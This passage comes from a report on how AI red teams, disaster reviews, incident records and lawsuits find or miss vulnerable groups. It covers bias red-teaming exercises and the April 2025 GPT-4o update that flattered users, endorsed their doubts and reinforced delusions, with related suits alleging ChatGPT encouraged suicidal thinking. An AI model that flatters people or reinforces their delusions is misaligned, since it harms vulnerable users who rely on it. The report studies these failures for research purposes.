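*STAR*'s treatment of disability shows that a varied group of testers can do little when the instructions are narrow. Only 46 per cent of the participants reported having no disability, and one in eight reported a disability affecting vision. Yet the instructions named targets only by race and gender, so no one was told to look for prejudice against disabled people. Testers could record afterwards that a conversation had mentioned disability, age, religion or sexual orientation. The researchers had left these out of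 the instructions because testers would have struggled to keep longer combinations of traits in mind.

Matching annotators to the groups targeted by attacks creates another gap in testing. The researchers relied on members of each group to judge the attacks on it, but they couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted, so these groups got less testing than the others. A lab that insists on matching risks doing the least testing for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

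The study found that the model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than its separate results for race and gender would predict. A lab that tested only for "women" and "Black people" could miss such a risk. But the researchers had listed these combinations of race and gender as targets before testing began, so the finding supports using a better list and doesn't show that the red team's members identified an omitted group.

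### What public exercises have added

Public exercises can include people whom a lab would never hire. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues argue in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) that such exercises can draw on the diversity of a whole country or region. One of their cases is an autumn 2024 pilot with NIST, the US standards institute. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled.

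But the organisers had fixed the scenarios in advance. Participants tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. Someone with diabetes might have found a danger in the meal planner that nobody had considered, but the film guide seems unlikely to have revealed any vulnerable group. For a second exercise, at a security conference, the organisers chose the red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the pilot. That is a good way to find people skilled at breaking models, but there is no particular reason to expect people who face unusual risks to score well.

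Kennedy and colleagues say the conference team came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, but they don't publish a breakdown or compare its findings with those of a less varied team. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that helped run the exercises, and have an interest in the method's success.

A red-teaming exercise in Singapore is a better test because the organisers asked participants what to test for. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran it with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 and described it in the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The exercise brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and another 308 people online. Participants acted as ordinary users and tested four models for cultural bias in English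 and regional languages.

Before the testing, the experts received a list of nine kinds of bias, which IMDA had adapted from a benchmark about American society. Each country's experts gave examples and voted for the kinds that concerned them most. The Indian experts added caste, and the South Koreans added physical appearance, which IMDA had dropped when adapting the benchmark. The Vietnamese experts pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam tends to work against the young.

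Caste is the closest example of an omission that participants caught. It was missing from the organisers' list, and participants then named it. The published totals don't show that it is a distinct risk, because IMDA counted caste under "unique challenges", together with concerns from other countries. At the in-person event, annotators accepted 77 per cent of the problems that testers reported in this category in regional languages, the highest share of any category, and 44 per cent in English, the lowest. Neither figure is for caste alone, and both count only answers that testers had already flagged, so they don't show how often the models were biased.

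The Singapore exercise corrected its own list, which has some value, but it didn't reveal a group that was new to the field. Weidinger and colleagues, also in 2024, suggested that testers elsewhere could substitute caste for race in *STAR*'s instructions.

The vote also left disability and sexual orientation without categories of their own. Both were on the original list, but no country ranked either among its top three. Indonesian participants had mentioned the association of gay people with AIDS, and South Koreans had mentioned less favourable attitudes to people who use wheelchairs or hearing aids. Participants could still have tested for such prejudice under "unique challenges", but a vote on priorities tends to favour concerns that many people share, so it is a poor way to protect small groups, even when the voters come from nine countries.

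The Singapore results on judgement are consistent with *STAR*'s. In one case, a model wrote a dialogue between three prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A Singaporean would recognise the racial stereotypes, but an annotator from elsewhere might not. In another case, a model accepted a false and insulting explanation of a Thai idiom about older women, an error that only someone who knew the idiom could catch.

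Annotators accepted 67 per cent of the reports in regional languages and 49 per cent of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' command of each language also affected the results. The two sets also had different annotators. Staff connected to IMDA scored the English reports, while one appointed annotator per country scored those in its own language. If that annotator didn't recognise a prejudice, having a varied group of testers couldn't make up for it.

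The organisers' choices also limited which groups the exercise could discover. Indian experts could add caste because IMDA had invited India, and a partner institute had helped to select them. The in-person event tested only one Indian language, Hindi. IndiaAI, a government body, has since planned a similar exercise that would cover more regions and languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) had a wider roster of over 80 participants from 14 countries, but it tested for data leaks, so they had less reason to discuss which groups the earlier bias tests had missed.

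None of these exercises tested whether a varied team finds more omitted groups than a uniform one. A lab could do so quite cheaply. It would date its list of affected groups, recruit one team from its usual pool and another from a much wider one, and ask both who else the system might harm. It would then test every suggestion with the same methods and annotators, and count the confirmed groups each team had added to the list. The wider team would still include only people the lab had managed to reach, which is why some organisations use referrals or contests open to outsiders.

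## After-action reviews of disasters

A red team has to guess whom a system might hurt, but investigators can find out whom a disaster hurt. An after-action review systematically examines what people planned, what happened, and why the two differed. Disaster records go back decades, while records of AI failures, which the next section covers, are still fairly new. The longer record lets us check whether reviews identify groups that the plans missed, and whether the next plan includes them.

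### How a review works

In an after-action review, people compare the plan with what happened, work out what caused each gap, and assign someone to correct it. The response to the 1994 earthquake in Northridge, Los Angeles, can be examined this way. The plan was to hand out emergency food stamps at distribution centres, but people had to queue for three to eight hours to apply, and many disabled people couldn't wait that long or couldn't get into the centres. People entitled to food aid went without it because the process worked only for those who could stand in line or send a friend. As a correction, the state agreed to a postal process for people on Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled. It sent them an application form, they posted it back, and it then sent them a letter with the address where they could collect the stamps.

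The story comes from *Saving Lives* (2005), a report by the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency. The story suggests a sixth step, trying the correction with someone who needs it.

The World Health Organization's guidance *After action review* describes the method as a structured discussion among the people who responded to an emergency. The short version in WHO's *Facilitators' manual for Debrief AAR* (2019) normally takes half a day and involves fewer than 20 people. That may be enough for a clinic's staff to work out why a vaccine arrived late, but it is a poor way to learn about patients the staff never saw, because those patients don't take part.

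The manual also has responders begin by comparing what they did with their plans, which doesn't reveal mistakes in the plans themselves. After a bomb exploded at the World Trade Center in 1993, the building's managers knew that they needed a way to evacuate disabled people, but their plan in 2001 told those people to gather at set points inside the building and wait for help. One man who escaped from the 80th floor on 11 September passed a room full of people with wheelchairs and walkers who were following the plan and waiting for firefighters, and all the people in that room died.

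An exercise rehearses an imaginary disaster. It can reveal a gap before a real disaster happens, but only if the gap affects people whom the designers or participants think of. A public inquiry examines a past event, as an after-action review does, but outsiders run it, often with legal powers to demand documents and testimony, and it takes much longer. WHO wants an after-action review to happen within three months of the end of an event. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry was still hearing witnesses about the country's preparations in the summer of 2023, more than three years after the virus arrived.

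### What officials knew before Katrina

In April 2005, before Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans on 29 August, the National Council on Disability warned the President that emergency planners often left disabled people out. Its two researchers had spent 16 months reading plans and reports and interviewing officials, emergency workers and disabled people. They described a shelter whose bathrooms were up a flight of stairs, and shelter staff who thought people with cerebral palsy were drunk or on drugs.

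The council's later accounts made this warning sound more impressive. In a statement on the 2006 hurricane season, the National Council on Disability (2006) called its report "eerily prophetic". In the letter to the President that opens *Effective Emergency Management* (2009), the council went further and claimed that the 2005 report had "laid out a scenario of a major hurricane striking the Gulf Coast". The 2005 report contains no such scenario. It discusses earthquakes, wildfires, the September 2001 attacks and several hurricanes, mostly in Florida, but it doesn't describe one hitting New Orleans. The council may have misremembered, but anyone who relied on the 2009 letter would credit the council with a prediction it never made.

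The general warning was right but not new. In 1983 a Californian training institute surveyed more than 1,200 agencies about disaster plans for disabled people and got 168 replies. Of the respondents who worked in public safety, 70 per cent said their organisation had no such plan or had one that would fail in a real disaster. The low response rate makes the figure unreliable, but the survey shows that the problem was on record 22 years before Katrina, and the 2005 report confirmed it with many new cases.

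Officials knew even more about residents without cars. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, shows that this knowledge achieved little. By May 2002, a study summarised by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had estimated that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport. Louisiana's planners then proposed an exercise covering 14 topics, including evacuation before a storm. FEMA officials thought it too expensive, so the state cut six topics, including pre-storm evacuation. Witnesses told Senate investigators that other studies and plans already covered pre-storm evacuation, but hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath.

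More than 300 people, nearly all from government, took part in the Hurricane Pam exercise in July 2004. In its scenario, a hurricane flooded New Orleans and killed 67,000 people. The organisers postponed a follow-up meeting that September because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel. When officials met to discuss transport in late July 2005, they estimated that they would need 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm to carry out stranded people afterwards. They also judged that this part of the planning was less than 10 per cent done. Katrina struck a month later, and no level of government had arranged the buses.

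The exercise produced a plan that rescue crews used to save thousands of people, by moving them from flooded houses to high ground first. But it didn't reveal people without cars as an overlooked group, because officials had already identified and counted them. The problem was that no one had both the money and the duty to hire buses for them.

The city's plans for residents with medical needs show how past disasters can mislead planners. According to *The New Orleans Scenario*, another chapter of the Senate's report, the city had no full list of these residents. It ran a shelter for them in the Superdome, a sports stadium, and only about 30 had come in each of two earlier hurricanes. The city's health director prepared for 600, plus a caregiver for each, though a review of either earlier storm could reasonably have concluded that this was far too much space. About 1,000 turned up the day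 before Katrina. Some needed dialysis or constant oxygen, and the shelter's rules excluded such patients. Staff moved between 450 and 500 of the most seriously ill to Baton Rouge.

### Who died, and who noticed

*Hurricane Katrina deaths, Louisiana, 2005*, by Brunkard, Namulanda and Ratard (2008), identified 971 deaths in the state. People aged 75 or older made up 49 per cent of them. In Orleans Parish, which covers the same area as New Orleans, Black adults died at 1.7 to 4 times the rate of white adults, depending on their age.

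The Vindicator newspaper reported in *Data analysis offers look at victims of Katrina* that about 60 per cent of the victims in a federal database were 65 or older, compared with about 12 per cent of residents. In a town of 10,000 people where ten died in the same proportions, six of the 1,200 older residents would die (5 per 1,000) and four of the other 8,800 (about 0.45 per 1,000), making older people about eleven times as likely to die. The real ratio may differ, because the database covered the whole northern Gulf Coast, while the 12 per cent refers to New Orleans and Louisiana.

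These figures confirm a distinct risk to older people. They don't show how much worse the storm was for disabled people, because neither count separates victims by disability. Many people over 75 have trouble walking, seeing or hearing, so the figures are consistent with the council's warning, but some of the dead may have been fit and unwilling to leave home. In 2006 the council said only that it thought disabled people had suffered more than they needed to, based partly on its earlier report and partly on data that had emerged since the storms.

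A committee of the US House of Representatives documented 90 failures in the response to Hurricane Katrina and the other Gulf Coast storms of that year. But *Assessing the Impact of Hurricane Katrina on Persons with Disabilities* (2007) found that the committee had paid little attention to disabled people's particular needs. Planners had also left disabled people out before the storm. A city that used the committee's list as a checklist could therefore have fixed all 90 failures and still bought buses without wheelchair lifts.

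The Nationwide Plan Review, a federal check of states' and cities' emergency plans after Katrina, did recognise the lack of planning for disabled people, and Congress passed a law requiring FEMA to employ a national disability coordinator. The National Council on Disability and others had described the omission before either response. The new post was a real change, but in 2009 the council found that most disaster planning still took place without disabled people or their organisations, despite mandates to include them.

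### The 2017 storms

Marcie Roth was FEMA's coordinator from 2009 to 2017, the year Hurricane Maria devastated Puerto Rico. She set up an office for disability and a reserve of 285 specialists to send to disasters. *Getting It Wrong* (Roth, Kailes and Marshall, 2018) reviewed the disasters between August 2017 and January 2018 for a coalition of disability organisations. It drew on thousands of calls to a hotline for disabled survivors, telephone meetings with hundreds of people, and interviews with advocates, health insurers, the Red Cross and others.

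Much of the 2018 report's criticism concerned problems the council had already written about in 2005, namely unequal access to shelters, evacuation, emergency information and federal aid. June Isaacson Kailes worked on both reports and had been documenting such failures since the 1970s. That experience gives her an unusually good sense of whether anything has improved, but it also makes her likely to look for problems she already knows. The 2018 report is called an "indictment" in its subtitle and is not a neutral audit.

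The most original part of the 2018 review may be its treatment of Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, where disabled people faced barriers in applying for FEMA's help that were specific to the territories. They are a narrower group than "people with disabilities", and a plan that worked in Texas could have failed them. To count them as an omission the review caught, we would also need to check whether FEMA's earlier plans for the islands had provided for them. For disabled people in general, the review confirmed what earlier reviews had found, even though FEMA had employed someone for eight years to prevent these problems.

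### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, examined how well the country had prepared for a pandemic. It found several flaws in the national risk assessment, including its treatment of vulnerable people. The 2019 assessment described an influenza-like pandemic and included a short section on vulnerable groups. The Inquiry thought this section was too narrow because officials hadn't thought enough about what, apart from age and illness, might put some people at greater risk.

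Most emergency plans didn't define vulnerable groups. The government's statutory guidance listed children, pregnant women, and people with mobility or mental health problems. Separate guidance from 2008 described vulnerable people as those "less able to help themselves in the circumstances of an emergency", which is so broad that it is nearly impossible to use. A council officer would still not know whether to include a healthy family of six in a two-bedroom flat, where a virus that spreads indoors would pass easily from person to person.

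Health inequality experts Clare Bambra and Sir Michael Marmot told the Inquiry that Britain entered the pandemic with large differences in health by income, ethnicity and region. The virus was more likely to sicken or kill people who were already disadvantaged. This comes close to a caught omission, because the Inquiry could point to groups missing from the older documents, which still exist, and there was evidence that those groups faced a greater risk.

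In February 2018, a government board preparing for pandemic flu had already recognised that someone should clarify the meaning of "vulnerable individuals", but too little was done about it. The Cabinet Office, which oversaw emergency planning, also had experts in its department who could have helped it identify vulnerable people, but it didn't consult them. An outside red team would have been useful in 2018 mainly if it had the authority to make officials finish that work.

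The first correction didn't originate with the Inquiry either, since the 2022 risk assessment already included new guidance for officials on considering whether an emergency would disproportionately affect vulnerable groups. The Inquiry welcomed the guidance but pointed out that it covered only the direct effects of an emergency and was vague about the side effects of the response. For instance, a lockdown can trap a woman at home with a violent partner even if neither catches the virus, and a list of people likely to become seriously ill would not include her.

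The Inquiry wants a single definition of vulnerability for the whole country. It would start from the characteristics that the Equality Act protects, such as age, race and disability, and be updated as information about an emergency comes in. The updating matters most, because the Act doesn't protect people for being poor, and poverty was one of the disadvantages that Bambra and Marmot had emphasised. A shared definition would help officials compare plans, but someone would still have to apply it to particular places. The Inquiry also suggests assessing risk locally as well as nationally, and this seems more likely to identify groups that central government has missed.

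The Inquiry also recommended regularly using red teams from outside government to challenge official plans. Red teams with suitable members and instructions might have questioned the narrow definitions earlier.

### Why the same lessons keep returning

In 1997 the California Department of Rehabilitation compared the problems that disabled people had reported after the 1994 Northridge earthquake with those reported after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco, and most were the same. Both sets of problems included inaccessible shelters, policies that may have discriminated against disabled people, and local organisations that could have helped if anyone had known about them.

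The National Council on Disability, which cites this comparison, blames agencies for not sharing what they learn. Staff turnover and distance make the problem worse. After the September 2001 attacks, Red Cross volunteers came to New York from all over the country, and some asked why disabled people couldn't get a neighbour to drive them, not realising the neighbours didn't have cars. A volunteer who learned this in Manhattan would take the lesson home to another state. In 2005, neither FEMA nor the civil rights office of its parent department had anyone who worked only on disability, so there was no obvious person to retain such lessons.

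Even people who have learned a lesson forget it without practice. One wheelchair user escaped from the World Trade Center in 2001 in an evacuation chair that had been under her desk. She had forgotten it was there until two secretaries reminded her. Another wheelchair user who worked there could recall only one demonstration of the chairs, shortly after the 1993 bombing.

The Associated Blind, a New York organisation most of whose staff had little or no sight, responded differently to the same bombing by working with the fire department on an evacuation plan suited to its staff and holding drills. On 11 September 2001, all of them got out safely from the ninth floor of their building, and they credited the planning and the drills. Their escape suggests that corrections last longer when the people at risk help to write them and regularly practise them. It doesn't prove that similar drills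 would have saved the people waiting on the 80th floor, because the Associated Blind's building wasn't one of the towers.

We can't estimate from these cases how often reviews fail. A well-learned lesson tends to disappear from the record because the next review has no failure to report, so counting only the repeated failures would make reviews look worse than they are. A fairer study would take every recommendation from one review and check, after the next similar disaster, which ones officials had carried out, how many of those had worked, and how many problems had returned anyway.

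### Waiting for harm, and choosing whom to ask

After-action reviews are worth doing if a similar event is likely, as it is with hurricanes, even though they come too late for the people already hurt. They also provide evidence that workshops can't, because they examine deaths and injuries that have actually happened.

Reviews can also miss groups because of the witnesses they choose, a problem that is easier to avoid. Responders at a meeting will talk a lot about radios and supply trucks. A disability organisation will hear about ramps and interpreters, but it could overlook a poor neighbourhood where hardly anyone knows it exists. The dead can't testify, and survivors who have lost their homes may have moved hundreds of miles away or have no time to answer questions.

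Official complaints don't fill the gap. Only 1 of the 85 civil rights complaints that FEMA received in fiscal year 2003 concerned disability, as did 18 of 288 the following year. The council thought many people were too busy surviving to complain or didn't know how, so anyone who relied on these figures without speaking to disabled survivors could mistake the problem for a minor one. The hotline that Roth and colleagues used is a better source in one respect, because callers chose to take part and could raise problems the reviewers hadn't considered. But it missed anyone without a working phone, and a hurricane can leave most of an island's residents without one.

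WHO also recommends reviews during an emergency, when officials can still change the response. A case from New York shows that people can find and help a group that a rule leaves out, even without a formal review. After the September 2001 attacks, a woman with a mobility disability asked FEMA for help with her damaged flat. The rules required her to meet an inspector there, but debris around the site made it impossible for her to reach the building, and FEMA stopped processing her application. A local disability centre took up her case, showed why people with mobility disabilities couldn't comply, and persuaded FEMA to waive the requirement for them while they still needed the money.

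## Incident reports, complaints and lawsuits about AI

Most harm from AI never gets an after-action review, because no single event prompts one. For example, a chatbot gives one person a dangerous answer in a private conversation, and a week later it gives someone else a different one. The record of such harm is scattered across complaints, newspaper stories, court filings, database entries and, occasionally, a lab's account of its own mistake. Assessors can find groups they missed in any of these sources, but some people are much more likely than others to appear in them.

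### Who gets into the record

| Record | Who writes it | What it usually contains about the people harmed | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaint | The person harmed | What happened, in their own words | People who don't know an AI was involved, or don't know where to complain |
| Press report | A journalist | A detailed story about a few people | People with undramatic stories, or with reasons to avoid publicity |
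| Incident database entry | Editors, mostly using press reports | A short label for the harmed party | Anyone the press missed |
| Lawsuit | Lawyers for the plaintiff | Detailed allegations, sometimes with internal company documents | People without a lawyer or proof |
| Post-mortem | The lab's staff | Often less about the people than about the fault | Groups the lab hasn't noticed or would rather not discuss |

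Complaint counts can badly distort the size of a problem. Suppose the city's housing assistant wrongly turns away 100 families who speak the majority language and 40 who speak Somali. If 20 of the majority-language families complain but only one Somali-speaking family does, the ratio of complaints will be 20 to one, although the ratio of families turned away is 2.5 to one. A manager who ranks problems by the number of complaints will put the Somali forms near the bottom. The single Somali complaint is still useful because it identifies a group the city can then test for.

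An assessor can also look through the harmed parties in incident databases and mark any that are missing from her own list. The AI Incident Database, a public collection opened in 2020, relies largely on news stories, which editors group by event. Its entries name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties allegedly harmed. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents by automatically scanning the news. The number of entries isn't a reliable measure of risk, since dozens of newspapers may cover one bizarre conversation and ignore a thousand wrongful refusals. The labels can also be too broad. If an editor records people who were having a manic episode as "chatbot users", the assessor won't learn about the mania from the label.

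### Chatbot users in mental distress

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not delusions or mania. In the system card for o1, a model released that December, OpenAI (2024) divided its standard test for forbidden content into 12 categories. Two concerned self-harm, and o1 got a perfect score on both. The others covered topics such as hate, harassment, sexual content, extremism, crime and personal data. The harder set of questions in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published the following April, also had a self-harm category but nothing on psychosis or emotional reliance.

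These tests mainly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model could pass every category and still encourage a man who believes number plates contain messages for him, because asking a chatbot to help decode them isn't forbidden.

By August 2024, OpenAI had identified people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot as a group at possible risk, but it had not measured that risk. During early testing of GPT-4o, some users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes these cases as apparently benign but in need of further study, and suggests that a more diverse population of users would help to define the risk.

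In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout, and published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. One likely cause of the sycophancy was that OpenAI had added a score for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like being agreed with.

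According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the safety checks that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, though the company also tested answers to questions about topics like suicide and health. None of the checks before release tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI hadn't yet built its research on emotional reliance into them. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the other tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

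Such a trial is poor at detecting harm to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be seven people in a trial with 10,000 typical users. If the update harmed all seven, the other 9,993 users' ratings would still decide the result. The seven might not give bad ratings either, since someone may be delighted when a chatbot confirms their delusion.

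OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's personality block a launch, and to consider letting volunteers try some models early. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus. But OpenAI's post-mortem was mostly about a fault in the model. The company mentioned mental health as a general concern and didn't identify people with delusions or mania as a group that needed separate tests.

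Journalists described the people affected more clearly. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, pointed to a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and noted that the pattern was older than the April update. Withdrawing the update therefore couldn't have protected people who had been harmed before it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) followed in July, prompted by Kashmir Hill's reporting on users who had spiralled after asking a chatbot questions. The commentary's author wanted to know how often such cases happened. Press reports couldn't show that, and only OpenAI had the conversations needed to estimate it.

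In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

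Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. In the spring, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a figure of 500 million weekly users, which would make about 350,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 750,000 in each of the other two categories. We can't add these numbers up, because some people belong to more than one category. The numbers are also rough. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, and that any system sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag some harmless ones. The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT made worse, since many would have been ill anyway.

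OpenAI also ran its new tests on the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which it had released without running them. A score of 1 would mean the model never gave a forbidden answer.

| Test | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |

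OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August version's 73 per cent failure rate on mania is not the rate to expect in ordinary conversations with people in a manic state. Still, its much better results on self-harm suggest that the older tests were a poor substitute for the missing ones.

The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared answers to difficult mental health conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test, which used a different baseline, the failure rate fell by about 90 per cent. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the three areas, so their ratings are also open to considerable dispute.

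### Was it a caught omission?

The risk assessment probably overlooked people with delusions or mania. The published list from December 2024 doesn't include them, and OpenAI has confirmed that the mental health test didn't exist when it launched the August model. Press reports had described the group by the spring of 2025, and the low score of 0.273 is good evidence of a risk that the existing tests had missed.

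It is harder to tell who deserves credit for the tests, because OpenAI doesn't say what persuaded it to add them. Journalists, people posting on forums, OpenAI's own researchers and the clinicians it consulted were all working on the problem in the same few months. Outsiders can claim less credit for the tests of emotional reliance, because OpenAI had named that risk itself in 2024. At most, public complaints could have moved it from a research project into the release checks.

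OpenAI announced the new tests nearly six months after the post-mortem, and it released GPT-5 in between. Beyond testing, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently, and that it would strengthen protections for teenagers.

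### Families in court

The parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 (*Raine v. OpenAI*), alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

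Whatever the court decides, OpenAI's tests did not leave this group out. The company had been testing for self-harm for some time, and o1 had scored perfectly. But the family's allegations concern months of conversation, and a model that responds well to a single question about suicide can respond badly to the same question after hundreds of messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company was working to improve. By October OpenAI had built a set of long test conversations from realistic scenarios in which failure was likely, and it estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on them. A team that checks only whether each group has its own test category would have missed the gap in testing long conversations.

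Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Some plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had drawn people into delusions, which is much closer to what the 2024 tests left out. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI had already announced the new tests by then, so these suits can't have been the reason for them.

### Abusive partners and the smart home

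Slupska (2019), in *Safe at Home*, reviewed 40 papers analysing the security of smart-home technology and found that their threat models almost entirely omitted violence between partners. Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, report that only one of the 40 explicitly addressed it. That one paper was dismissive of the danger and left potential victims responsible for protecting themselves.

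The reason is that such systems treat anyone with a login as trusted. A smart lock keeps out a burglar, who has no login, but a husband who bought the lock and set it up has one, and he may be able to see when his wife comes home or cancel her access from his phone. When security experts worry about insiders, they nearly always mean a company's disgruntled employees. They also tend to value technically difficult attacks, whereas an abusive partner usually needs only the app's ordinary controls.

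Slupska and Tanczer found these threats with a standard procedure, in which a company asks what it is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it and whether the analysis was any good. They applied it to a smart lock, with an abusive partner as the attacker. Choosing remedies is harder, because a camera that lets a man spy on his girlfriend could also help a woman feel safe after she has left him. Removing the feature to protect people from abuse would therefore hurt some of them.

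Other research supports the claim that the risk is real. *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on first-hand and second-hand accounts of abuse through devices such as thermostats, hidden cameras and GPS trackers. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 adults in which 51 per cent had experienced some form of abuse through technology. Of those, 37 per cent said it had happened in a relationship with a current or former partner, or about 19 per cent of everyone surveyed. The survey covers all abuse through technology, so the figure for smart homes alone must be lower.

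The 40 papers Slupska reviewed are therefore evidence of an omission in the earlier research literature, but not of what manufacturers had considered in private. The review doesn't seem to have changed the standard tools much. Six years later, *Threat Me Right* (2025) still found that existing threat-modelling tools did not always fit cases where an abuser uses a product exactly as its designers intended.

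### What Apple changed after AirTag complaints

Apple introduced the AirTag, a small tracker for keys and bags, in April 2021. Any nearby Apple device can relay the tag's location to its owner, which makes it good for finding a lost wallet but also for following a person. Apple wrote in *An update on AirTag and unwanted tracking* (2022) that it had taken unwanted tracking seriously in the design and had built in alerts from the start.

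The alerts worked better for some victims than for others. A tag made a sound when someone moved it after three days away from its owner. If a man hid one in the car of a woman he lived with, it would be near his phone every evening and might never make a sound. These women were a distinct group among stalking victims. People with Android phones were also more exposed, because Apple's tracking app didn't run on them.

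Apple made its first big change within a few months. *Apple's First Major AirTag Update Addresses Serious Privacy Concerns* (BGR) reports that it cut the delay from three days to a random time between 8 and 24 hours. That would help someone whose stalker lived elsewhere, but a tag could still stay silent if the victim went home to the stalker every night. *Apple to increase the privacy of AirTags after stalking reports* (Gurman, 2022) describes more changes in February 2022, after several people had reported that stalkers were using the product. Apple said misuse was rare, but it added a warning during setup that tracking people without consent is a crime in many places. It also planned earlier alerts, a louder sound, and a way for people with recent iPhones to locate a hidden tag precisely. Apple said these changes came from its own evaluations and from discussions with safety groups and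 the police. In May 2024, three years after the AirTag went on sale, Google announced that it and Apple were bringing alerts about unwanted trackers to both Android phones and iPhones (Google, 2024).

We know more about what happened before the launch because some of the victims sued. The plaintiffs in *Hughes v. Apple*, filed in 2022, alleged that Apple had released the AirTag despite warnings from advocacy groups (Insurance Journal, 2024). According to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Dozens of Lawsuits Over AirTag Stalking After Class Action Denied* (2026), internal documents revealed in the case show that Apple knew its safeguards would only "deter as opposed to prevent" malicious use, and acknowledged that it should have consulted domestic abuse organisations about its tracking policy before shipping the product. Apple also reportedly received more than 40,000 reports of stalking in the AirTag's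 first three years.

If the documents are as the plaintiffs describe them, Apple had identified stalking victims as stakeholders but failed to consult the organisations that knew most about them. Outsiders rarely get such good evidence of this kind of omission, because a company has no reason to publish a list of the people it didn't consult. But the lawsuit came after advocacy groups had found the omission, if they gave the warnings the plaintiffs describe, and after Apple had made most of its changes.

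Apple's defence against AirTag stalking claims shows why harm to a group is hard to establish in court. MLex's *Apple says US AirTag stalking case not right for class certification* (2025) reports Apple's argument that the harm came from other people's conduct, in circumstances that differed markedly from person to person. A federal judge in California refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone whom stalkers had tracked with an AirTag, according to Mealey's' *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (March 2026). MacRumors attributes the decision to differences between state laws and the individual nature of each incident. The victims then had 28 days to file separate suits, and by May there were more than 30. These suits describe individual cases in detail, but women who still live with their stalkers are unlikely to file one, and those who never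 found the tag can't.

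## Health equity audits

A health equity audit compares who needs a service with who receives it and benefits from it. After changes are made, the comparison is repeated. People who never complain or sue may still appear in the service's routine records, where an auditor can count them. British public health teams have done these audits since the early 2000s, often on cancer screening or services that help people stop smoking.

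### The audit cycle

The *Health equity audit guide for screening providers and commissioners*, written for England's National Health Service (NHS), divides an audit into six stages. For a county's stop-smoking service, they might look like this:

1. The council, the clinics and other partners agree on what to study.
2. Analysts draw up an equity profile, which compares the people who smoke with the people who use the service.
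3. The partners agree on local action that could do most to narrow the gaps.
4. They decide what to do first.
5. They secure the money and the changes to the service.
6. They review progress and measure the gaps again.

A one-off report of inequality stops after the second stage. For example, an audit in Derbyshire found that men, especially younger men in deprived areas, were less likely than women to attend a free check-up for heart disease and related conditions. The finding is useful, but without a second measurement nobody can tell whether the county did anything that narrowed the gap.

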